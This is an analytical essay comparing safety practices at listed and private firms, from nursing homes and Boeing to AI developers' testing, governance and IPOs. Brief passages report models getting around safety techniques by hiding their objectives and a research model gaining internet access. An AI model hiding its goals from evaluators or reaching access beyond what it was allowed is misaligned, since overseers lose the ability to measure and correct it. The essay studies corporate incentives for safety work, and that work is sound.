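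After purchase, the death rate among the homes' patients rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, relative to other homes. But the purchased homes also began admitting healthier patients, so this comparison understates any harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the distance between a patient's residence and nursing homes as an instrument. Patients tend to choose a nursing home nearby, so two people in similar health may end up in homes with different owners because of where they live.

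This method gives an 11% increase in deaths. Since 0.3 points is about 2% of the usual death rate, that rate must be roughly 15 in 100, so an 11% increase means between one and two more deaths per 100 patients. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated a 10% increase, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

After a purchase, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, spent 3% less time per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, who do more of the medical work, and seem to have maintained care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients, who depend more on the assistants. Homes' official quality ratings also fell.

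The purchases also raised the homes' costs. Interest payments rose by more than 200%, and the homes paid more in rent and fees to their owners. Their reported profits did not change, which suggests the funds made their money in other ways.

Accounting for how far patients live from each nursing home helps correct for differences in which patients go where, but it does not fully correct for how funds choose which homes to buy. Gupta and colleagues did not find that deaths were already rising before the purchases, so the results probably do not just reflect homes that were in decline. The harm varied considerably between patients, and some may have benefited.

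Most of these homes' competitors were private too, so the study compares one kind of private owner with others. It shows that leaving the stock market, or never joining it, does not protect customers from an owner with strong reasons to raise returns. Differences in owners' incentives may explain the contrast with Cohn and colleagues' results. An injured worker stops production and may sue, whereas the average nursing home gets 75% of its revenue from the government and many patients go to the closest home, so quality can fall without costing the owner much business.

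### Greenhouse gases and other pollution

Pollution is an even clearer case of harm that falls mostly on others. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compared American companies' greenhouse gas emissions between 2007 and 2016, using Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records. It separated independent private companies from those owned by buyout funds and similar investors.

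The records come from two programs. One covers about 8,000 large facilities in many industries, and the other covers about 1,300 of the largest emitters, mainly power plants.

| Average yearly emissions per company | Broader program | Largest emitters |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | 4.3 million tons | 17.8 million tons |
| Independent private companies | 2.3 million tons | 5.0 million tons |
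| Private companies' emissions after adjustment | 33% lower | 72% lower |

The adjustment accounts for revenue, assets, debt, the share of assets in buildings and equipment, industry, state and year. Shive and Forster measured emissions in logarithms, so their estimate of −0.399 for the broader program means that a private company emits about 67% as much as a comparable listed one (e^(−0.399) ≈ 0.67). The difference remained when they matched each private company with a listed one of similar size in the same industry. The EPA was also less likely to penalize independent private companies, though that result was weaker in the matched sample.

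Before adjustment, independent private companies emitted more per dollar of revenue than listed ones, but many of the private companies are in industries that pollute heavily. After adjustment, they emitted about 44% less per dollar than listed companies in the broader program. This result depends on how well the adjustment accounts for industry.

As with nursing homes, it matters who the private owner is. Companies owned by buyout funds did not clearly differ from listed ones. They made up only 2.3% of the companies with emissions data, so a real difference could have gone undetected, but their average emissions were closer to those of listed companies.

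The independent private companies are unusual too. In energy, the most common kind is a cooperative owned by its customers, who may live near the power plant and breathe its smoke. Their behavior is weak evidence of how a company owned by its founders or by venture investors would act.

Shive and Forster cite a theory by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that could explain the gap. A shareholder with a tiny stake feels little personal responsibility for what a company does, so a company with many shareholders may gradually put profit first even if most of them dislike pollution. A family that owns a whole factory cannot avoid the responsibility so easily. Pollution is the kind of harm to others that Roe distinguishes from short-termism.

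Earnings pressure may also contribute to pollution. Among listed companies, Shive and Forster found higher emissions where the share price reacted more strongly to earnings news. But emissions were also higher where chief executives had been promised large payments if they lost their jobs, which should have given them less to fear from the market. A 2022 study described by UCLA Anderson Review gives more direct evidence. It found that companies released 15% more toxic substances in quarters when they met or just beat their forecasts than in quarters when they missed or beat them by a wide margin.

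### Boeing's 737 MAX

Testing a product before anyone uses it can delay sales as well as cost money, which makes the problem slightly different from that of injuries and emissions, which happen while a company is operating. Two well-documented failures, one at a listed company and one at a private company, show how this pressure can work. Both are closer than a factory accident to the checks an AI developer makes before releasing a model.

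Boeing, a public company, received certification for its 737 MAX airliner from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, in March 2017. A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after receiving a false sensor reading.

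The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff in 2020, lists production pressure first among its five themes. Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus's new A320neo airliner, so it had strong reasons to cut costs and keep to its schedule. The other themes are faulty assumptions about the design, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing's influence over the regulator.

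According to the committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA or airlines, and it kept assuming that ordinary pilots would cope, although most of them did not know that MCAS existed.

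A sales promise gave Boeing a financial reason not to draw attention to the MCAS software. Boeing had designed the MAX so that pilots of earlier 737s could switch to it without simulator training, which airlines would have had to pay for. Under a 2011 contract, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA had required that training. If Boeing had honestly described how hard an MCAS failure was to handle, the FAA might have required it.

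These pressures came from a competitor and a customer, and none of the committee's five themes is about Boeing's share price. A private manufacturer that had fallen behind Airbus would have faced the same deadlines and could have signed the same contract. Being publicly listed may have made Boeing's managers more anxious to avoid a delay, but showing this would take separate evidence, such as records of managers considering an earnings target when they made decisions about tests.

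### OceanGate's Titan submersible

OceanGate was a private company run by its founder, Stockton Rush, who helped design the Titan submersible and piloted it. It imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic in June 2023, killing Rush and four passengers. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced the results of a two-year inquiry.

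*USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) says investigators found that the main cause of the Titan incident was OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering procedures for safety, testing and maintenance. The company never had the Titan certified by an independent body. Its window was rated for a depth of 650 meters, according to The Jerusalem Post, but the Titan repeatedly went almost six times as deep, to about 3,800 meters.

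According to Marine Technology News, the inquiry also found that OceanGate had not worked out at what point parts of the design would fail and had not followed the manufacturing and testing specifications Boeing drew up for it. It said the company relied on sensors to warn of damage to the carbon-fiber hull, but kept using the submersible even though their readings changed after the 80th dive. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that OceanGate had not tested the Titan adequately and did not know it was damaged (Fatimah, 2025, *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws*).

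Money was part of the explanation, since the Coast Guard's inquiry described a workplace culture that put the company's finances ahead of safety, according to The Washington Times (2025). But Rush was aboard the Titan, so he had more to lose than any shareholder. He evidently thought it was safe enough, so his decisions look more like overconfidence than like knowingly trading a future loss for a present gain.

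The argument that owner-managers will be careful because they bear the consequences of their mistakes works only if they judge the risk correctly or let someone correct them. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Rush ignored safety warnings and avoided regulation. He also had the authority to overrule people who disagreed with him.

### Comparing the two failures

Boeing tested the 737 MAX's software, got a worrying result and kept it from people who could have acted on it. OceanGate skipped standard tests on the Titan and did not stop when its own sensors gave a warning. More testing might have saved the Titan, but the 737 MAX also needed someone outside Boeing to see the results.

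The Boeing and OceanGate cases illustrate that neither a stock market listing nor a founder's control guarantees proper testing. They cannot show which is safer, because both became famous for ending in disaster, and a comparison of failure rates would also have to include the listed and private companies whose tests worked. The two companies also differed in size, industry and regulation, any of which may have mattered more than who owned the shares.

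Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2014 working paper by Omesh Kini and colleagues that found product recalls were more likely at companies with more debt. Debt isn't necessarily the cause, since badly run companies may both borrow more and make more faulty products. The finding concerns debt rather than stock market listing or earnings targets, so it is most relevant to companies that buyout funds have left with heavy debt.

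Cohn and Wardlaw also cite studies of transport companies with similar results. Two found that serious accidents were more common at airlines with lower profit margins, and a third found that trucking companies with lower market values had more violations at roadside inspections. Customers in both industries have trouble judging safety before they buy, so a company short of money can save on maintenance without immediately losing business.

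## Safety work at listed and unlisted AI developers

Both listed and unlisted AI developers have cut back on safety work. OpenAI, which has never been listed, appears to have broken the industry's best-known promise about safety research, and testers have accused it of rushing its safety checks. Meta, listed since 2012, has received some of the lowest safety grades of any large developer.

Several AI developers went public in 2026, so whether their actions count as those of a private or a public company depends on the date. Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba had all listed long before they sold chatbots. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February, and SpaceX then went public. According to AllMind's *Anthropic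 IPO Preview* (2026), SpaceX's June prospectus covered a $75 billion share sale that valued the company at $1.765 trillion. Anthropic listed on 19 November. Anything xAI did before SpaceX went public, or Anthropic did before its own listing, counts as the action of a private company.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was less than a fifth of everything OpenAI would use. Suppose it had secured 100 units. The team would get 20, or an average of five a year. If the company used 500 units in a later year, the team's five would be 1% of the total.

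The team seems not to have received even the 20% of computing power it was promised. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, though it never came close to using its 20%. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products.

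OpenAI had no publicly traded shares and no analysts' forecasts to meet. But it was short of chips, and those its safety team used were unavailable for training or running products. Researchers can also leave a private company in frustration, so departures like those Bernstein found after IPOs are not by themselves evidence of stock market pressure.

### Shorter tests in 2025

Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to check new models for dangers from months to days. Testers had about six months to check GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week for a model due in April 2025. Eight people familiar with the testing said it had become less thorough because of pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

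OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation could well save a lot of time. But one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months, which suggests that a few days of testing would miss some problems even with better tools.

Boeing, a listed company, was under similar pressure with the 737 MAX.

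In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it tests for severe risks. The new version allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any such decision.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

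Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023, its safety policy had committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities, whatever other companies did. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the change, reports that version 3.0 of the policy removed this commitment on 24 February. Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, outside expert review in certain cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that it called ambitious but nonbinding. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

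Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The argument is that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and the world might be no safer. That is a serious concern, but a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the developer most, which is also when competitors are likely to be close behind. A developer that will stop only if the others do has promised very little until someone gets them all to agree.

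Anthropic also raised $30 billion from private investors that month, at a valuation of $380 billion. A private developer can thus face large financial decisions and safety decisions at the same time, though the timing doesn't prove that investors wanted the change. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a critic's argument that fundraising and competition shaped Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety rules did.

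The critic's account does not fit everything Anthropic did. The company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February by saying he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Department of War also designated the company a national security risk, a designation Anthropic is still fighting in court.

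In a single month, Anthropic gave up one expensive commitment and kept another. It lost a group of customers and some of its reputation with others by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but a long pause in training could have lost it its place among the leading developers.

### OpenAI stops training for eleven days

OpenAI had made no comparable promise to stop, but according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August. Since October it has trained its most advanced models without live internet access, and it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

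Eleven days without training its best models is a real setback for a company in a close race. OpenAI accepted it while private, so Altman didn't have to worry about how the share price would react the next morning. But the pause was short and followed an incident, so it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would hold back a finished product for months, or whether a listed OpenAI would have behaved differently.

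### Late safety reports at Google and xAI

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025. About three weeks later it published a safety document, which outside experts found short on detail. Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) covers an open letter in which British politicians said this broke the transparency commitments Google had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was meeting those commitments. It had called the model experimental, though the public could already use it.

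Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. It published a model card (a summary of the model's abilities and tests) and a separate report on dangerous capabilities. Google's ownership had not changed, so criticism may have contributed to the improvement.

xAI took longer than Google had. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published a model card only in August, about six weeks later. It was then a private company under Musk's control. Publishing late also does not mean testing late. A developer may have finished its tests before release and been slow to write them up, but outsiders cannot check its decision until they see the results.

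### Meta's record

Meta published a policy on severe AI risks in February 2025. When it released its Llama 4 models two months later, it described its tests for weapons, cyberattacks and child safety only briefly and gave few results. Careful testing mattered more for these models than for most, because Meta let anyone download them and could not take them back if it later found a danger.

Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (Horwitz, 2025) revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The same year, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of whether changes to its apps might harm users, which would let product teams release features sooner. Meta said it would automate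 only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new or complicated ones.

Outside shareholders are hard to blame for this, since Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes. He may care about the share price himself. But Meta had fallen behind OpenAI and Google in AI, and a private company in its position would also have hurried.

### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks independent experts to grade developers' safety practices. Its winter 2025 *AI Safety Index* graded eight companies in December 2025, before Anthropic, Zhipu or xAI's new parent company went public.

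| Developer | Ownership at the time | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | unlisted | C+ |
| OpenAI | unlisted | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | listed, through Alphabet | C |
| xAI | unlisted | D |
| Zhipu | unlisted | D |
| Meta | listed | D |
| DeepSeek | unlisted | D |
| Alibaba | listed | D− |

On the usual American scale, where a C+ is worth 2.3 points, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and a D− 0.7, the five unlisted developers average 1.52 and the three listed ones 1.23. This gap is weak evidence that ownership affects the grades. Of the 56 ways to choose three companies from the eight, 14 give an average of 1.23 or lower, so if ownership had no effect, a gap at least this big in favor of unlisted companies would still occur by chance a quarter of the time.

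The grades also depend on what companies publish, so a developer that tests carefully but says little about it will score badly. Chinese and American companies answer to different regulators and customers, which may also affect their grades. The two highest grades went to developers whose founders talked about the dangers of AI from the beginning, and this may explain the grades better than ownership does.

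### What developers spend on safety

Spending would be a better measure for this purpose, but there are hardly any figures. Listed companies disclose their research expense but do not show how much of it goes to safety, and private companies usually publish neither figure. The amounts developers announce are often for outside grants, such as the $10 million OpenAI offered in December 2023 for research on controlling very capable AI. We can infer little from them about a developer's own budget.

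A published safety budget would also be easy to inflate. A developer could count all its work on making models follow instructions reliably, which is useful for safety but also makes the models easier to sell. The number of safety researchers has become less informative because, according to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A company might do more safety work with fewer people, or keep the same number of people but give them less computing power. OpenAI's experience in 2023 and 2024 suggests that the figure to ask for is the computing power given to safety work.

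### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026. On 11 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an interview to Fortune. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes the interview as the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list that year. Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of the current concerns about safety. He wanted to work on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as happy to do this "as a private company."

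Public alarm about AI was high that week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had just resigned from Anthropic, writing that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On the day Fortune released the interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI development needed to slow down.

But safety cannot be the whole reason for the delay. According to AllMind, OpenAI had already said on 8 June, three months before Coxon resigned, that a listing "may be a while". Albergotti (2026), in *The real reason not to IPO*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have moved far from their early days as research laboratories, when they had no revenue models or Wall Street analysts to worry about. On this view, a listing threatens research in general, not only safety research.

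Slowing business could be another reason to wait, though the evidence in September was against it. Estrada reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that month that annualized revenue had grown by 20% from June to July and revenue from businesses by 32%. Growth like that would make a listing easier. But by early December Fortune reported that OpenAI's growth rate had stagnated, and managers who saw a slowdown coming might have preferred to wait.

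The pause in training, which began nine days after the interview, makes Altman's explanation somewhat more credible. Still, a company that had already decided to wait would lose nothing by giving safety as its reason. His remark is more useful as evidence of what he believes. He runs a leading developer and knows what its investors already ask of it, and he apparently thinks safety work would be easier without a listing.

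### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June, which it said gave it the option to go public. It published its prospectus on 26 October, and its shares, offered at $83 each, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's governance structure "novel". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It has five classes of shares, only one of which was for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

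The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and its trustees are not supposed to have any financial stake in the company. The seven founders can choose the other three directors because they jointly hold a special share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no right to profits. Public shareholders cannot elect any director without the founders' support.

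Outside investors actually lost some formal power when Anthropic listed. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, sets out how the board worked shortly before the IPO:

| Who elects directors | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | 4 |
| Common shareholders | 2 | none |
| Investors with voting preferred shares | 1 | none |
| General shareholder vote, with a founder majority | none | 3 |

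Several of Anthropic's big investors have no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both through nonvoting shares. Both also supply it with computing power and have contracts that give them other rights.

The trust is not fully independent of the founders. They helped select the first trustees, who now choose their own successors. The trust also needs outside approval to fill one of its four board seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The trust's membership gives some support to the second conclusion, since its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health and a recent appointee, Ben Bernanke, ran the US central bank.

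Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL. A hostile buyer would then need more than one election to replace the board.

### Who could stop a release

Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final word on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit rule that a decision to release such a model must go to the board.

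A nonprofit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business and can appoint or remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety standards. Ordinarily, though, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, points out that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where the prospect of profit may influence them. OpenAI has taken some precautions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

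OpenAI's history is a reason not to rely too heavily on legal powers. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its legal authority to fire Altman. Most employees threatened to leave, investors objected, and Altman was back within four days. A later review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. The episode still showed how much pressure employees and investors could exert on a private company's board, since most of the directors who had removed Altman lost their seats.

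### What Anthropic told investors

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Nolan reports that Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that misaligned models might take harmful actions on a large scale without human involvement. Anthropic also said that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which might reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. It warned that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

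Companies write these sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long section is weak evidence that a company is concerned about the risks. However, a company is legally liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, which makes the factual parts more reliable than a blog post. This is one advantage of listing, but OpenAI's filing is still confidential.

The filing is less revealing about what Anthropic would give up for safety. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, reads it as an admission that Anthropic doesn't fully maximize profits. But he thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices, because it wanted to sound like a normal business. In his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. It also expects to lose to competitors if it doesn't build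 AI that helps improve itself.

Anthropic had taken the same position on slowing down in February, when it was private, so its approaching IPO may have made little difference. Amodei's September warning is consistent with that position, since a company can call for a slower industry while refusing to slow down first.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that a prospectus covers harm to other people only where it might become a cost to shareholders. The filing mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions workers losing their skills. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document about such effects. In Roe's terms, these effects are harm to others, not short-termism.

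Investors knew that Anthropic might put other goals ahead of profit. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount. Those who bought shares in November accepted those terms, although they may have assumed that the company would rarely need to choose between profit and its other goals.

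### The money and the first weeks of trading

The sale did not leave Anthropic short of money. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after costs from the sale and from shares it sold privately to seven technology companies. It already had $131 billion by Mowshowitz's count. Its contracts, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, required payments of $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026 and about $900 billion in total over a much longer period.

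Existing shareholders received only about $2 billion of the proceeds. Anthropic's IPO was therefore very unlike the 90 cash-out listings that Asker and colleagues studied. It was closer to the listings in the tax data, after which companies tended to do more research.

Anthropic's share price swung widely in the first two weeks. It closed about 17% above the offer price on the first day, which valued the company at $1.76 trillion. It fell to $88.91 on the second day, and *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reports that it dropped below $83 within a week. On 28 November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. By 4 December, the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune.

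Anthropic's safety work can hardly have changed much in two weeks, so these share price movements don't show what investors think of it. But an employee with shares worth $1 million at the offer price would have had about $1.17 million after a day, less than $1 million within a week and $1.45 million soon afterwards.

Some people doubt that Anthropic's culture will last. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to stay focused on safety as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. Most of that growth came before the listing. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and wanted AI companies to compete on safety.

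### Too few companies and too little time

By early December, Anthropic had been public for just over two weeks and had not yet reported a quarter's results as a listed company. Its managers had therefore never had to choose between a safety test and an earnings target that investors were watching. Any effect of the listing on safety work could take more than a year to appear, as the effect on patents did in Bernstein's study.

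Bernstein also had hundreds of companies on each side of his comparison, while the leading American AI developers include only one that listed, in November, and one that postponed. Suppose Anthropic tests its next model for 30 days, after testing the previous one for 40, while OpenAI's testing time stays the same. Anthropic's listing might be the reason, but the new model might also be a minor update, or Anthropic might have automated more of its tests. Comparing a single pair of companies can't show which explanation is right.

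The comparison also has a severe selection problem. If Altman meant what he said, OpenAI stayed private because it already expected to do more safety work, and a later comparison would wrongly attribute that work to private ownership. Anthropic already had the joint-highest safety grade when it listed, which would make listed companies look better for a reason unrelated to listing. SpaceX adds little evidence, because xAI changed its parent company and became publicly traded within a few months, and most of SpaceX's business is in rockets and satellites.

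OpenAI rewrote its safety rules in the autumn of 2026 after an incident of its own, while Anthropic was preparing to list. Both companies were training more capable models than before. The distinction between listed and unlisted developers is also unclear, because Amazon and Google, both listed, owned large stakes in Anthropic while it was private, so their shareholders already had an interest in how fast it grew.

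## How market pressure would reach an AI developer's safety budget

An AI developer can cut back on safety by doing less safety research, which takes staff and computing power, or by shortening pre-deployment testing, which mainly takes time. Cutting research is the easier way to raise this quarter's profit, while shortening tests does more to help a developer keep growing fast.

### A developer $100 million short of its target

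A hypothetical listed developer has revenue of $15 billion a quarter and spends $300 million of it on safety research. Early in the quarter, its managers see that profit will fall $100 million short of analysts' forecasts. Cutting the quarter's safety research spending by a third would close the gap.

The developer also plans to release a new model at the start of the quarter and expects it to earn $2 billion a quarter. Its testers ask for six more weeks. A quarter has 13 weeks, so by waiting the developer would give up 6/13 of $2 billion, or about $0.9 billion.

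| | Cut safety research by a third | Delay the model by six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Effect this quarter | profit $100 million higher | revenue $0.9 billion lower |
| As a share of quarterly revenue | 0.7% | 6% |
| What outsiders notice | probably nothing | a late release |

If the developer reports total research expenses of $5 billion a quarter, investors are unlikely to notice a cut of only 2%. The cut is harder to make at short notice, though. Managers who discovered the gap with a month left would have to stop all safety research for that month. They would also save little on chips rented under long contracts, because the developer pays for those no matter who uses them. But they could move the chips from safety researchers to paying customers, which would raise revenue without changing total spending.

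The delay involves much more money. If half of any extra revenue becomes profit, each week of testing costs about $77 million in profit, and releasing the model nine days early would close the same gap as the research cut. The $0.9 billion estimate is probably too high, since some customers would keep paying for the older model in the meantime. It could also be too low if a competitor released first and kept the customers.

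A private developer would forgo the same $0.9 billion, so most of the pressure on testing does not come from being publicly listed. The $100 million gap, however, exists only because analysts published a forecast. A private developer might have a similar target in a loan agreement or a budget agreed with investors, but it would not face a new public one every three months.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the dispute such a delay would cause. The safety team wants more tests, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief sees a shortfall for the quarter. Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve any launch, including its effects on computing bills, customer contracts and executives' pay. In this example, the company would lose almost $2 billion from a 90-day delay, or 13% of the quarter's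 revenue. A board that had already planned for that would find a six-week delay easier to accept.

### Why a listing might squeeze safety

Much of the benefit of safety work goes to people who own no shares in the developer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer worth $1.5 trillion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion, including the developer's entire value. Its shareholders can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so the risk costs them $15 billion on average and the world $100 billion. Research that halved the risk would be worth $50 billion to the world but only $7.5 billion to shareholders.

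Disclosure does little to close this gap. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts rather than their results.

A private owner has the same reason to underspend. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out Hart and Zingales's theory of why a listing could make things worse. If a bidder offers $110 for shares trading at $100 and plans to recover the money by cutting safety work, a shareholder with 1,000 shares gains $10,000 by accepting. She might give up $1 million to keep the company safe, but if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that her shares decide the outcome, refusing is worth $1 to her. Most shareholders therefore accept, and boards that fear such a bid may cut safety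 work before one arrives.

Hart and Zingales add that directors often believe, incorrectly, that they have a legal duty to maximize the share price. Neither part of the theory fits Anthropic well, because its founders hold a majority of the general vote, which makes a hostile bid very difficult, and its directors must consider other interests under its legal form. Both pressures are a bigger worry for a listed developer without such protections.

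Safety work also meets the main condition of Stein's model, that investors cannot see what managers have cut. Investors cannot easily tell whether the safety team had enough chips or whether the testers had enough time.

The benefits of safety spending may also come late. Research on controlling much more capable models might not be useful for years, if ever, whereas cutting it raises profit immediately. This delay is less of a problem in AI than in most industries, because developers release new models every few months and can quickly use a technique that works. It is hardly a problem for pre-deployment testing, which can reveal a dangerous ability within weeks.

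Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* has already advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit how Anthropic makes money from its most capable models. It also told them to look for information about safety incidents, testing and monitoring. Analysts who ask about both could sometimes encourage safety and sometimes discourage it, much as they seem to do with the prevention of workplace injuries.

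### Why investors might leave safety alone

Investors in AI developers are paying mainly for growth. Morningstar's figures imply that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in July, so its value at the end of its first day of trading was about 27 times that. A $100 million profit shortfall hardly matters at such a price. If investors weighted surprises as in the earlier example of Stein's model, they would lower their profit forecast by $20 million a quarter, or $80 million a year. At a required return of 10%, that would cut the company's value by $0.8 billion, or 0.05% of $1.5 trillion.

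Managers may still care more about a narrow miss than this arithmetic suggests, because the executives Graham and colleagues interviewed believed that investors see one as a sign of hidden trouble.

The six-week delay for testing could reduce the company's value much more if investors want growth. Suppose they extrapolate from the shortfall in the same way. Revenue comes in 6% below expectations, so they lower their forecast of future revenue by a fifth of that, or 1.2%. If the company's value falls in proportion, it drops by about $18 billion, over twenty times as much as after the profit shortfall. This assumes that investors mistake the delay for weak demand, and a company that explained the delay convincingly would lose less. But expectations are high, and Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth of 45% in three months disappointing.

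Stock market investors who want growth probably put less pressure on a developer to cut safety research than to shorten testing. If they later shifted their focus to profit margins, as investors did with oil producers, the developer would be more tempted to cut its safety research budget.

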